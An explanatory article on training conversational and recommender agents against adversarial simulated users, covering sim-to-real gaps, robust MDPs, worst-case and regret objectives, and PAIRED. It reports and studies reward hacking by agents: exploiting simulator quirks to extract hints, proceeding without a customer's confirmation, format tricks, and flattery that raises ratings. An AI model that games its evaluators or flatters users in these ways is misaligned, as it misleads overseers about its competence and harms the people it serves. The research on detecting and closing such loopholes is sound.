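# Adversarially trained user models as worst-case opponents for conversational and recommender agents

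## What is an adversarially trained user model?

An adversarially trained user model is a computer model that simulates a person using an AI agent and learns to make the agent perform badly. Developers can use one to train or test conversational agents, such as booking assistants and customer-service bots, and recommender agents, which choose what to show or suggest to someone next. They hope that an agent able to serve the most difficult plausible user will also cope with everyone else. Most agents learn from a much easier simulated user, who is patient, clear and agreeable, and some of what they learn does not carry over to real people.

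In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to handle orders for an online shop. A larger language model played the customers, who stated every detail clearly. The training score depended only on whether the shop's database ended up in the right state. By that measure, success with these customers rose from 46.7% to 53.9%. The researchers then replaced some of the customer's sentences with a note that they were inaudible. When the missing sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained model went ahead 78% of the time, although a real customer whose answer was inaudible might have said "no". During training, its customers had always been audible, and the score had not rewarded checking.

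### How an agent learns from its users

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It has a policy, a rule for choosing its next message, action or recommendation based on what has happened so far. The user responds, the policy chooses again, and at some point the training program assigns a reward, a number that measures how well things went. One complete conversation or recommendation session is called a rollout. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a rollout, so the agent can learn to ask a tedious question early on if it leads to the right booking at the end. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which only the agent learns and the user is part of the environment.

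The reward is often crude. In the movie-ticket task from *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton et al., 2016), a dialogue counted as a success if the agent answered all the customer's questions and booked the right tickets within a maximum number of turns, and as a failure otherwise. Other designs also subtract a small amount for every turn to keep conversations short.

Bao and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language-model agents. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average and makes the messages in the better attempts more likely. In the plain version, every message in an attempt gets the same credit. Bao and colleagues point out that a message asking for a missing date is credited equally with one that repeats a failed search. Training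 can therefore reinforce a careless habit when the attempt succeeds.

All this takes many conversations, more than 5,000 for one of the shop agent's training runs. Few businesses would put that many customers through the early stages. Recordings of past conversations cannot replace them, because they cover only the situations that earlier systems reached and don't show how a user would have answered a question that nobody asked. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, add that the best strategy is probably not in the recordings. Developers therefore use a simulated user, a program or model that stands in for a person while they train or test a policy.

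### From scripted customers to language models

Simulated users are older than language models. An early statistical version, from 1997, predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone. It had no goal, so its conversations lacked direction. The agenda-based simulator of 2007 fixed this with rules. It starts with a goal and keeps a stack of things to say or ask, which it updates during the conversation. Li and colleagues' simulated movie customer worked this way. It might know the film, the date and the number of people, and want to learn what else was available. They also added noise to imitate an agent that mishears. This kind of simulator behaves consistently, but developers have to write new rules for each domain.

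Simulators learned from recorded conversations removed some of that labour. Kreyssig and colleagues trained a neural simulator on conversations between real people and a restaurant-information system, then trained one policy on it and another on an agenda-based simulator. The policy from the learned simulator did better, both on the agenda-based simulator and with real people. Two years earlier, Li and colleagues had warned that learned simulators make mistakes and that a policy can learn those mistakes, so that failed conversations count as successes.

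Language models have mostly replaced both families. *MUSE* (2026) divides them into prompted and fine-tuned models. Prompting means telling an off-the-shelf assistant to act as a customer with a given request. This needs no further training, but developers train assistants to write thorough, well-organised and grammatical text, which people asking for help seldom do. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) reports that better assistants make worse simulated users. It also describes user models fine-tuned on the human side of real conversations. When these models played the user in coding and mathematics tasks, the success rate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The fine-tuned models had not been trained to be difficult, only to behave more like people.

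Fine-tuned user models have the opposite fault. They sound natural but drift from the assigned task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, counted a simulated conversation as valid only if the user conveyed at least 80% of the assigned request, ended the conversation properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The best earlier simulator managed this in 14.1% of conversations, and their own, UserLM-2.0, in 46.2%. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes another fine-tuned simulator, built specifically for training agents. Part of its training data comes from people who explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, and the simulator learns to write similar private reasoning before it answers.

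Research on recommenders has developed in a similar way. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) lists agenda-based, neural and language-model simulated users for conversational recommenders, and notes that the agenda-based ones are the easiest to inspect. In recommendation without conversation, the simulated user may produce no text, and the policy learns from clicks, skips and ratings.

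### The adversarial user

An adversarial user is a simulated user optimised to lower the policy's score, whereas the simulators above follow rules or imitate people. In the full method, the user and the policy both learn, and each is the other's training environment.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, built such a pair for persuasion, emotional support, empathetic conversation and haggling over second-hand goods. Their procedure, MASP (mentalized adversarial self-play), alternates between training the agent and training the user model. First, the researchers freeze the user model and let the agent converse with it. After each turn, a separate frozen model estimates how far the user's beliefs, wishes and intentions have moved towards the goal, such as donating to a charity. The agent gets reward for that movement and for reading the user's state of mind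 correctly. Then the researchers freeze the agent and train the user model, which gets reward for not moving. A judge also marks each of the user model's replies as rational or irrational for a person in that state of mind, because otherwise the user model would learn to refuse everything. The cycle then repeats, and the user model gets less reward for a form of resistance that the agent has learned to handle.

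The arrangement has a precedent in robotics, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, in which a second model learns to push a simulated robot off balance. In both cases the designer wants a policy that performs well in the worst case. A policy gets its lowest score from some user in a plausible set, meaning users who behave as a real person could, and the best policy by this standard is the one whose lowest score is highest. The usual standard is the average score over whatever users the simulator produces, which can be high even when the policy serves one type of customer badly every time.

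Liu and colleagues optimise an adversary and train an agent against it. Much of the related research does only one of these. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for the user tactics that make an agent fail most often at a given task. A language model reads transcripts of earlier attempts and rewrites the simulated user's instructions, perhaps telling the user to reveal information later. This is a stress test, because the agent never trains on the rewritten instructions. Bao and colleagues trained agents on harder users, but they omitted sentences at random instead of searching for the omissions that would hurt the agent most.

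### Three uses of the word "adversarial"

Papers on simulated users apply the same adjective to quite different things, and a reader who searches for it will find all of them.

The term can mean the worst-case opponent just described. It can also mean a simulated user trained to fool a discriminator, a model that learns to tell simulated users from real ones. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to improve a simulator for a mental-health support chatbot. The discriminator guesses after each user message whether the session is real, the simulator learns to prefer replies that fool it, and the researchers train a new discriminator for the next round. Gul and colleagues do something similar with UserLM-2.0, retraining their discriminator every 25 training steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to exploit it by writing much longer messages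 over fewer turns. This kind of training doesn't use the agent's score, so a simulator that fools the discriminator may be easy or hard to serve, depending on the people in the data.

"Adversarial" can also describe a malicious user, someone who tries to talk a model into producing forbidden output. The term is used loosely, though. The "adversarial user stress test" in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) includes users who seek harmful content, but also users who contradict themselves, users who hurl insults, and users who speak of harming themselves, who are in no sense attackers. A practical way to separate the cases is to ask whether the user should get what they came for, which is true of a difficult customer but not of an attacker. Sharma and colleagues draw the same distinction, and describe their user as hard to deal with but neither malicious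 nor attempting a jailbreak (getting around a model's safeguards).

The worst-case opponent is the subject from here on, and "adversarial user" always means that.

### Loopholes and susceptibilities

A loophole is a way to score well with a simulated user that would not work on real people. The shop agent that stopped waiting for a "yes" had found a passive one. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of training data for tool-using agents, describes a more active kind called "user-simulator hacking". A language model playing a customer tends to phrase things predictably, and an agent can learn which prompts draw out extra hints or favourable answers. The agent's training reward then rises, but it gets no better at the job. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that a simulator that goes along with the agent's mistakes creates another loophole, because the agent can work for the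 simulator's approval and neglect the task.

A susceptibility is a weakness in real people that a policy can exploit just as well after release as in simulation. Flattery is the best-documented example. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed whatever they had done or did not. People who got the endorsement came away surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other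 people did. The preference for flattery persists even when people have tried alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

The two faults can look identical during training because both raise the reward. A more realistic simulator would fix only one of them. Its simulated customers would no longer give hints on cue for the policy to exploit, but a policy rewarded for ratings would still learn to flatter, because even perfectly lifelike customers would enjoy flattery.

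Training against an adversarial user raises two questions. The first is whether this removes loopholes or just leads the agent to find new ones that work on the adversary. The second is what stops the adversary from becoming impossible to serve. For example, the easiest way to make a shop agent fail is to never give it the order number, and no policy can overcome that. Researchers therefore impose goal preservation, which requires a difficult user to still want the assigned outcome and supply the information needed to reach it. The user can still give the order number late, in pieces, or in the middle of a complaint about something else.

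## How does a policy exploit its simulated user?

A policy can exploit a simulated user wherever the simulator behaves differently from a person and the difference raises the reward. The policy doesn't need any intent to do this, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned reward.

The problem is older than language-model simulators. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulated users and humans the major limitation of training with simulated users, and notes that a policy overfitted to one simulator may do badly with another or with people. In the same year, Kreyssig and colleagues found that their policies trained on a rule-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with that simulator, but in only 45.5% with a neural one. Policies trained on the neural simulator transferred much better, succeeding in 96.6% of dialogues with it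 and 94.0% with the rule-based one. Even so, the policy that did best with the neural simulator did not do best with the rule-based one, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to exploit the neural simulator's faults.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users on τ-bench, a set of airline and shop customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. In the study, 451 people and 31 language-model simulators played the same customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the easiest. The study did not train the agent on these simulators, so the gap of up to 14 points was present before any training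 that could widen it.

Simulated customers tend to volunteer a full name, an email address, an order number and a date at the start, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return. People were also terser and ruder. Of their messages, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. People used more accusing language, while GPT-4o changed its approach about twice as often. The researchers counted these habits with word lists and pattern matching over whole conversations, so the figures don't show how anyone responded to a particular mistake.

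Zhou and colleagues built an index that scores simulators out of 100. For a habit such as politeness, the score is 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. Equal rates score 100, and the politeness rates above score about 48. The index averages four behavioural scores with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success with the simulator tracks its success with people and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The people were also playing roles, so the human figures only approximate the behaviour of real customers.

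Better instructions did not close the gap. When the researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a 50-task trial. Four models fine-tuned to behave like users or other people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the assigned task. A low agent score can therefore reflect a faulty simulated user rather than a realistic one, and any method that rewards a user model for lowering the score risks rewarding such faults.

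Small differences can also add up over a conversation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proves a limit on how much. Take a fixed policy and a conversation of H turns. Let δ₁ be the distance between the simulator's likely replies and real users' likely replies at the first turn, δ₂ the distance at the second, and so on, where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. Let R be the largest reward available in one turn. The policy's expected total reward in simulation then differs from its expected total with real users by at most

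R × [H·δ₁ + (H − 1)·δ₂ + … + 1·δ_H].

Early errors count more because they affect every later turn. If the error is δ at every turn, the sum grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, from 28δ for seven turns to 105δ for fourteen. This is an upper bound, and the real gap may be far smaller.

The proof also assumes a fixed policy, and each δ is an average over the conversations that this policy has with real users. Training changes the policy, and so changes the conversations. A simulator can be accurate in ordinary exchanges and badly wrong in the unusual ones that a policy trained to maximize reward steers it into, so a good average realism score before training is only limited evidence that the simulator will stay accurate during training.

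### The loopholes

The simplest loophole is the simulated user's predictable phrasing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model playing a user gives nearly the same reply whenever it meets the same situation, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. If an agent finds a wording that draws a hint from the simulator, that wording will therefore probably keep working, but it would work on only some people.

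Early disclosure is easier to see in a transcript. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent had to discover a user's hidden goal by asking questions, and was rewarded for the information it gained. The standard instructions told the simulated user to reveal things gradually, as a real person might, so it usually had more to reveal. It treated "is there anything else you'd like to add?" as a cue for the next piece, and the agent soon asked little else. The agent earned high rewards in training but failed on more complex tasks where it needed to ask about a precise constraint. The researchers then wrote stricter instructions for the training user, without optimising it against the agent, and kept the standard instructions for testing.

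Simulated users that go along with the agent's mistakes may also give away the answers. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* reports that off-the-shelf models playing users leak correct answers too soon. They can do this because they have the correct solution, which they need to respond sensibly to the agent's attempts.

These two faults affect the reward differently. In the study's document-editing task, the reward was the overlap between the agent's final text and a reference text, so a phrase leaked from the reference would raise it directly. Praise would not raise it, but a simulated user who approves a bad edit also withholds a correction the policy might have learned from. Agreement does raise the reward directly when the simulated user grades the agent's work, and models give generous ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeded people's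 by 18% of the scale.

Training on such a user gave mixed results. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, with an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-7B as the user, then tested it with a much larger Qwen model that it had not seen in training. Gemma's editing score fell from 32.2 before training to 26.1 after, and its conversations became about 60% longer. Its accuracy in a maths-tutoring task rose from 82.3% to 89.3%, possibly because a maths problem has a single right answer, so success depends less on how the user behaves.

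An agent trained with a simulator that had first been fine-tuned on example conversations scored 34.6 in editing and 91.5% in maths. The paper describes this fine-tuning as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but the examples came from conversations in which the large Qwen model played the user, and the same model played the user in the test. The agent may therefore have improved because it trained with an imitation of the test user.

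The last loophole is a drifting persona or intent. A user who forgets that they wanted a refund is easier to satisfy, and one who slips into the role of a helpful assistant may start doing the agent's work. This drift is well documented. Gul and colleagues found that fine-tuned user models wander from their task, and Zhou and colleagues saw one such model, UserLM-8B, open conversations by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Neither study shows a policy learning to cause the drift, so this loophole has weaker support than the others. It would also depend on the reward, because an agent rewarded for the final state of a database fails if the customer forgets the refund.

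### A temperature experiment

The most direct experiment on predictable phrasing is in *LOGIGEN*, by a team at Baidu and Tsinghua University. They twice trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer requests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The only intended difference between the two runs was the user's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The user answered a given message in nearly the same way every time at 0.1, but its answers varied at 1.0.

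The team then tested both policies on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, at intervals during training. They ran the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, and again with GPT-4.1, which neither policy had encountered.

The policy trained with the predictable user earned more reward in training, and earned it sooner, than the policy trained with the varied user. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the first policy's score stayed high to the end. With GPT-4.1 as the user, its score on the retail tasks climbed until about step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The second policy's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and it finished ahead.

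The policy could serve GPT-4.1 fairly well at step 600, but then lost some of that ability while its training reward still looked good. If GPT-4.1 were just a harder customer, that would explain a lower score throughout, but not a score that rose and then fell.

The design has only one training user and one unseen user, so some peculiarity of GPT-4.1 could account for part of the fall. No people took part, so the winning policy may have its own loopholes that happen to work on both models. The curves are also consistent with either a policy that learned to extract hints or one that forgot how to deal with variety, because both would perform worse with a new user. Counting the hints in the transcripts would help separate these two explanations.

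In the team's headline result, their best model succeeded in 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer in both training and testing. They trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, but their experiment shows that testing with the training user can miss this kind of failure.

### Testing with held-out users

A developer can use the same plot as a routine check. Before training, the developer sets aside several simulated users, ideally based on different models, with at least one fine-tuned on real people's messages. The developer saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals, runs every copy on the same tasks with the training user and with each held-out user, and plots the scores against training steps.

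While the training and held-out reward lines rise together, the policy is learning something that carries over to other users. If the held-out lines flatten while the training line keeps climbing, the extra reward reflects skill with one simulator. If the held-out lines fall, the policy is getting worse at the job. The distance between the lines means little by itself, since some users are harder to serve. The point where the lines diverge matters more, and the transcripts from around that point are the most useful to read. If the developer uses a held-out user to decide when to stop training, that user no longer counts as held out, so the final result needs to be measured with another one.

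Suh and colleagues checked how well such a test predicts what people think. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The reward was the average of two judge models' scores for each conversation. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 and the share of choices that each trained assistant won against the untrained one.

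| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with a held-out fine-tuned user | People's choices won against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained on the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user, but their scores differ by almost ten points with the held-out user. In this case, the assistant that scored higher with the held-out user also did better with people.

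The held-out simulated user was less reliable for measuring how much an assistant had improved. The assistant trained on the role-playing user gained about 12 points with the held-out user, yet people liked it no better than the untrained one. One likely cause is that the judges used to score this test had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant could have learned what those judges favor as well as how the simulator behaves. The tasks also differed, since the people did only writing tasks. A careful version of the test would change the judge as well as the user, and would use long conversations. When Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user with one trained on a variant of the role-playing user, the gap widened with every turn.

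Held-out users reveal loopholes but not susceptibilities. If a policy learns to flatter, the lines will still rise together.

### Can the policy predict the simulator?

A drop in score with held-out users does not show what the policy learned. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tried another test, using a simulator that stands in for an institution instead of a user. Their policy reads a set of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions, and writes a plan to maximize its score under them. Another model, Gemini-3-flash, identifies the actions in the plan and calculates the result. The policy rediscovered many loopholes that real regulators had since closed. The researchers also wanted to rule out the possibility that a plan scored well because its wording suited Gemini.

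Liu, Mou and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans that answered the same prompt at the same stage of training, where one plan had earned points and the other had not. They asked the policy model which plan in each pair the scoring system would prefer, showing the pair in both orders. The model was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was right 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick the plan shown first. They take this as evidence that the policy was exploiting the rules and not the simulator's preferences.

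That inference is weak because reinforcement learning can reinforce a habit that works without teaching the model to explain why it works. The agent that kept asking whether there was anything else might have failed the same quiz. A high score would also have been ambiguous, because a model might pick the winning plan just by recognising which plan is better.

In a more direct test of the simulator's accuracy, eight annotators checked whether Gemini had correctly read the actions in 64 plans from early, middle and late in training. Two annotators judged each plan, and they accepted Gemini's reading in 115 of the 128 judgements (89.8%). Easy cases raised this rate, since all 36 judgements were favourable for the 18 plans in which Gemini had found no relevant action. Of the 46 plans in which it had found some, both annotators accepted the reading for 34.

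A similar check would suit simulated customers. People would read the agent's message and the simulator's reply, then judge whether a real customer with the simulated customer's goal could have answered that way. Conversations from late in training deserve the most attention, because by then the policy has had time to find messages that produce replies no real customer would give.

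## Why would a worst-case user close loopholes?

Testing with held-out users reveals a loophole only after a policy has learned it, whereas worst-case training is meant to remove the reward for learning it. The policy is scored by its result with the least favourable user. A trick that depends on one simulated user's quirk will fail with a plausible user who lacks the quirk, so it earns no reward.

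### The objective

The developer looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π in Π of [ min over u in U of J(π, u) ].

Π is the set of policies that training could produce. Each u is a user model, a rule that gives the probability of each possible reply to any conversation so far, and U is the plausible set. J(π, u) is the expected return, the total reward of a rollout averaged over the rollouts this policy and user might produce, since both choose their words partly at random. The inner minimum finds the user with whom a given policy does worst, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. Because the user is chosen after the policy, the choice can target that policy's weaknesses.

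If every real customer behaves like some member of U, this objective guarantees that the policy's average score with real customers will be at least its minimum over U, whatever the mix of customers. The usual average over simulated users is a good forecast only if the simulated mix matches the real one. The guarantee does not cover people outside U.

### Robust Markov decision processes

The objective is older than conversational agents. The standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (the probability of each next state after each action). In a conversation, the state can be everything said so far and the action is the agent's next message, so the transition probabilities describe how the user will reply. An unrealistic simulated user is therefore a set of wrong transition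 probabilities.

Operations researchers met the same difficulty with probabilities estimated from limited data. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, both observe that the best policy can change a great deal when the estimates are slightly off. They replace the single estimate with a set of probabilities that the data do not rule out, and choose the policy with the best worst case over that set. Iyengar describes this as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy, and an adversary who has seen it picks the probabilities under which that policy performs worst. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses past observations to build a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and then maximises the worst case over that region.

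For small problems a computer can find the answer exactly by working backwards from the last turn. Let V_n(s) be the best worst-case total still obtainable from state s at turn n. Then

V_n(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of E_p( r + V_{n+1}(s′) ) ],

where a is an action, P(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for what follows it, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, one standard version of this calculation took a little under twice as long as its ordinary counterpart. Neither Iyengar nor Nilim and El Ghaoui needed a learned adversary, because a short calculation finds the worst probabilities in each state. A conversation has far too many states for such a table. A trained adversarial user takes the place of the exact minimum, and may fail to find it.

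The backward calculation also requires an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose at every step without being constrained by its earlier choices. Iyengar shows how this can produce an impossible probability, using an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and reveals its colour later. The chance of red is one third in every possible urn. But if the adversary can switch urns between the two announcements, it can use one with no blue balls for the first, so the chance of "not green" is one third. It can then use one with no green balls for the second, so the chance of red given "not green" is also one third. The overall chance of red falls to one ninth.

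A simulated customer chosen afresh at every turn has the same defect. The customer might deny having a receipt in one message and quote from it in the next. Each reply is plausible on its own, but it is implausible that one person would give both. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, an earlier and shorter paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui compare an opponent who must fix the probabilities once with an opponent who may change them at every step. The fixed opponent suits the statistics better, but that game seems hard to solve, so they solve the changing version and accept a more pessimistic answer. For user models, this means U should contain whole people whose habits persist through a conversation, not just acceptable replies. Researchers have several ways to impose this consistency, which are part of the later question of plausibility.

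### A worked example

In an invented example, a shop agent is scored on how many of 20 orders it completes correctly. The plausible set contains three simulated customers. Customer u1 recites the entire order whenever the agent uses a certain stock phrase. u2 rarely reacts to the phrase. u3 never reacts to it and also writes short, careless messages.

| Policy | u1 | u2 | u3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
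| Honest help | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Trick A | 15 | 3 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Policy C | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 | 4 |
| Trick B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

Suppose at first that training can produce only two behaviors. Honest help means asking for each missing detail and checking before acting, while trick A means using the stock phrase and acting on whatever the customer replies. Training on u1 alone produces trick A, which scores 15 against 6 for honest help. Training on the average of all three customers still produces trick A, because its 15 with u1 outweighs its failures with u2 and u3. The worst-case standard favors honest help, whose lowest score is 5, compared with 1 for trick A.

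The calculation rules out A because A's lowest score is below honest help's lowest score, without any need to identify A as a trick. In general, a loophole closes when some plausible user is immune to the trick and the trick scores lower with that user than honest help does in its own worst case. Loopholes often meet this condition because they rely on a quirk of one simulator, whereas asking for a missing date works, more or less, on anyone who knows the date.

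Training on the hardest customer alone would not give the same protection. If another trick scored 12 with u3 and 2 with the others, a developer who trained only on u3 would get that trick, exchanging one loophole for another. With the worst-case objective, the opponent would switch to u1 or u2 as soon as the policy adopted the trick. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for letting the opponent learn, since a robot trained against a fixed opponent could overfit to its pushes. Their procedure alternates between training the two models. In the original two-policy example, this process can settle on honest help and u3. Neither side gains by changing, because u3 is the most damaging customer for honest help and honest help is the better policy against u3.

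### The price of pessimism

Suppose training also produces policy C, which fills in the likely details from past orders and asks the customer for a single "yes". It is quick and accurate for u1 and u2, but does slightly worse than honest help with u3, who says "yes" without reading. C now has the highest average score, 7.3, but honest help is still best by the worst-case standard because its lowest score is 5 and C's is 4.

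That choice is hard to defend if most real customers resemble u1 and u2, because each of those two groups loses three completed orders in 20 so that u3's group can gain one. Judging an agent by its lowest score with any user model ruled out a trick earlier, but here the same method rules out a real improvement. This pessimism reduces ordinary performance, and the loss grows as the plausible set includes rarer and more difficult people.

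The loss from planning for the worst case can be modest. Iyengar measured this loss in simulated stopping problems, where the decision maker repeatedly chooses whether to continue. With a set of probabilities wide enough for 95% confidence, the robust policy lost about 15% of its value under the estimated probabilities, but achieved more than two and a half times the ordinary policy's value under the worst probabilities in the set. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, so caution sacrificed little elsewhere. These were small, preliminary experiments on random numerical problems, and they don't establish how much a shop agent would lose.

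Developers can also use a milder standard than the worst case. Pinto and colleagues describe their aim in terms of conditional value at risk, the average score over the worst fraction of cases. For the worst two of the three customers, trick A averages 2, honest help 5.5 and policy C 6.5. By this standard, trick A is worse than honest help and policy C is better, at least with these numbers. Pinto and colleagues control the fraction indirectly, by limiting how hard the opponent can push. A stronger opponent concentrates training on worse cases.

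Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, adjust how consistently the opponent chooses its most damaging action. A random opponent amounts to ordinary training, while one that always chooses the most damaging action gives the most robust solution but makes a good policy hard to find. They start with the random opponent and make it more consistently damaging as the policy improves. In simulated walking and navigation tasks, their policies outperformed those from the original method. Because the opponent is fully adversarial by the end of training, the gain comes from easier learning rather than a milder final goal. Stopping partway would also make the final goal milder.

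### A loophole that every user shares

Trick B asks the customer to write out the order in the format of the shop's database, which any language model can do but few people could. It scores 7 with all three customers, while the lowest score for honest help is 5, so Trick B ranks higher under the worst-case standard.

Selecting by the average would have picked C. In this case, worst-case training makes the outcome worse for real people, because it rewards a trick for working on every simulator. A better search or longer training would not change the result, since the trick works on every user in the set. The developer has to add a user on whom it fails, perhaps a customer who answers a request for database format with "what?". Five customers played by one language model under five personas may all write the format correctly, in which case they count as one customer for this purpose. A worst-case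 user can protect only against tricks that fail on at least one user in the set.

### The impossible user

The opposite mistake is to put too much into the set. If we add a customer u4 who never gives the order number, every policy scores 0 with u4, so the lowest score is 0 for honest help, both tricks and policy C. The worst-case objective then cannot rank them, and a training run that settled on trick A would be optimal under that objective.

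A column of zeros lowers every policy's average by the same proportion, so ranking by average keeps the policies in the same order. But it makes every worst-case score zero, so those scores no longer distinguish the policies. The same problem can arise with a user who isn't wholly impossible. If every policy scored 1 with u4, the lowest scores would all be 1 and trick A would again tie with honest help.

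An adversary trained to lower the score will look for u4. Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent success, and Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In one experiment, their opponent added twisting forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and they raised the cap on its strength in stages. After the opponent reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. A policy learns nothing from an opponent it cannot affect, because all its attempts earn the same reward and training has no better attempt to reinforce.

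### Regret and PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues replace the lowest score with the largest regret. The regret of a policy with a given user is the best score that any policy could get with that user, minus the score this policy gets:

regret(π, u) = [ max over π′ in Π of J(π′, u) ] − J(π, u).

The adversary now looks for the user with the largest regret, and the developer looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Every policy scores 0 with u4, so regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by playing u4. It is rewarded only for finding users whom another policy could have served better.

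In practice nobody knows the best possible score. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a method by Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second agent. The protagonist is the policy that the developer wants to train. The antagonist attempts the same tasks and learns to do well where the protagonist does badly. The adversary designs the tasks. After both agents have attempted a task several times, the adversary's reward is the antagonist's best result minus the protagonist's average result. If the task also rewards quick solutions, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the tasks get harder as the protagonist improves.

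The researchers tried this with mazes, where the adversary placed the walls, the start and the goal. An adversary rewarded only for lowering the agent's score tended to build mazes whose goal was unreachable, while the PAIRED adversary built longer and longer solvable ones. On a hand-designed test maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the score-lowering adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. The experiment included an optimised adversary and a policy trained against it, but the adversary designed mazes rather than acting as a user.

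The paper also gives a payoff table in which maximizing the worst-case score selects a bad policy. One policy scores 0 in both of two situations, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximizing the worst-case score selects the first policy, which is useless, because 0 is more than −1. Minimizing the largest regret selects the second, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first. Dennis and colleagues prove a general version for cases where outcomes divide into successes and failures, the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. In these cases, every policy with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds wherever success is possible.

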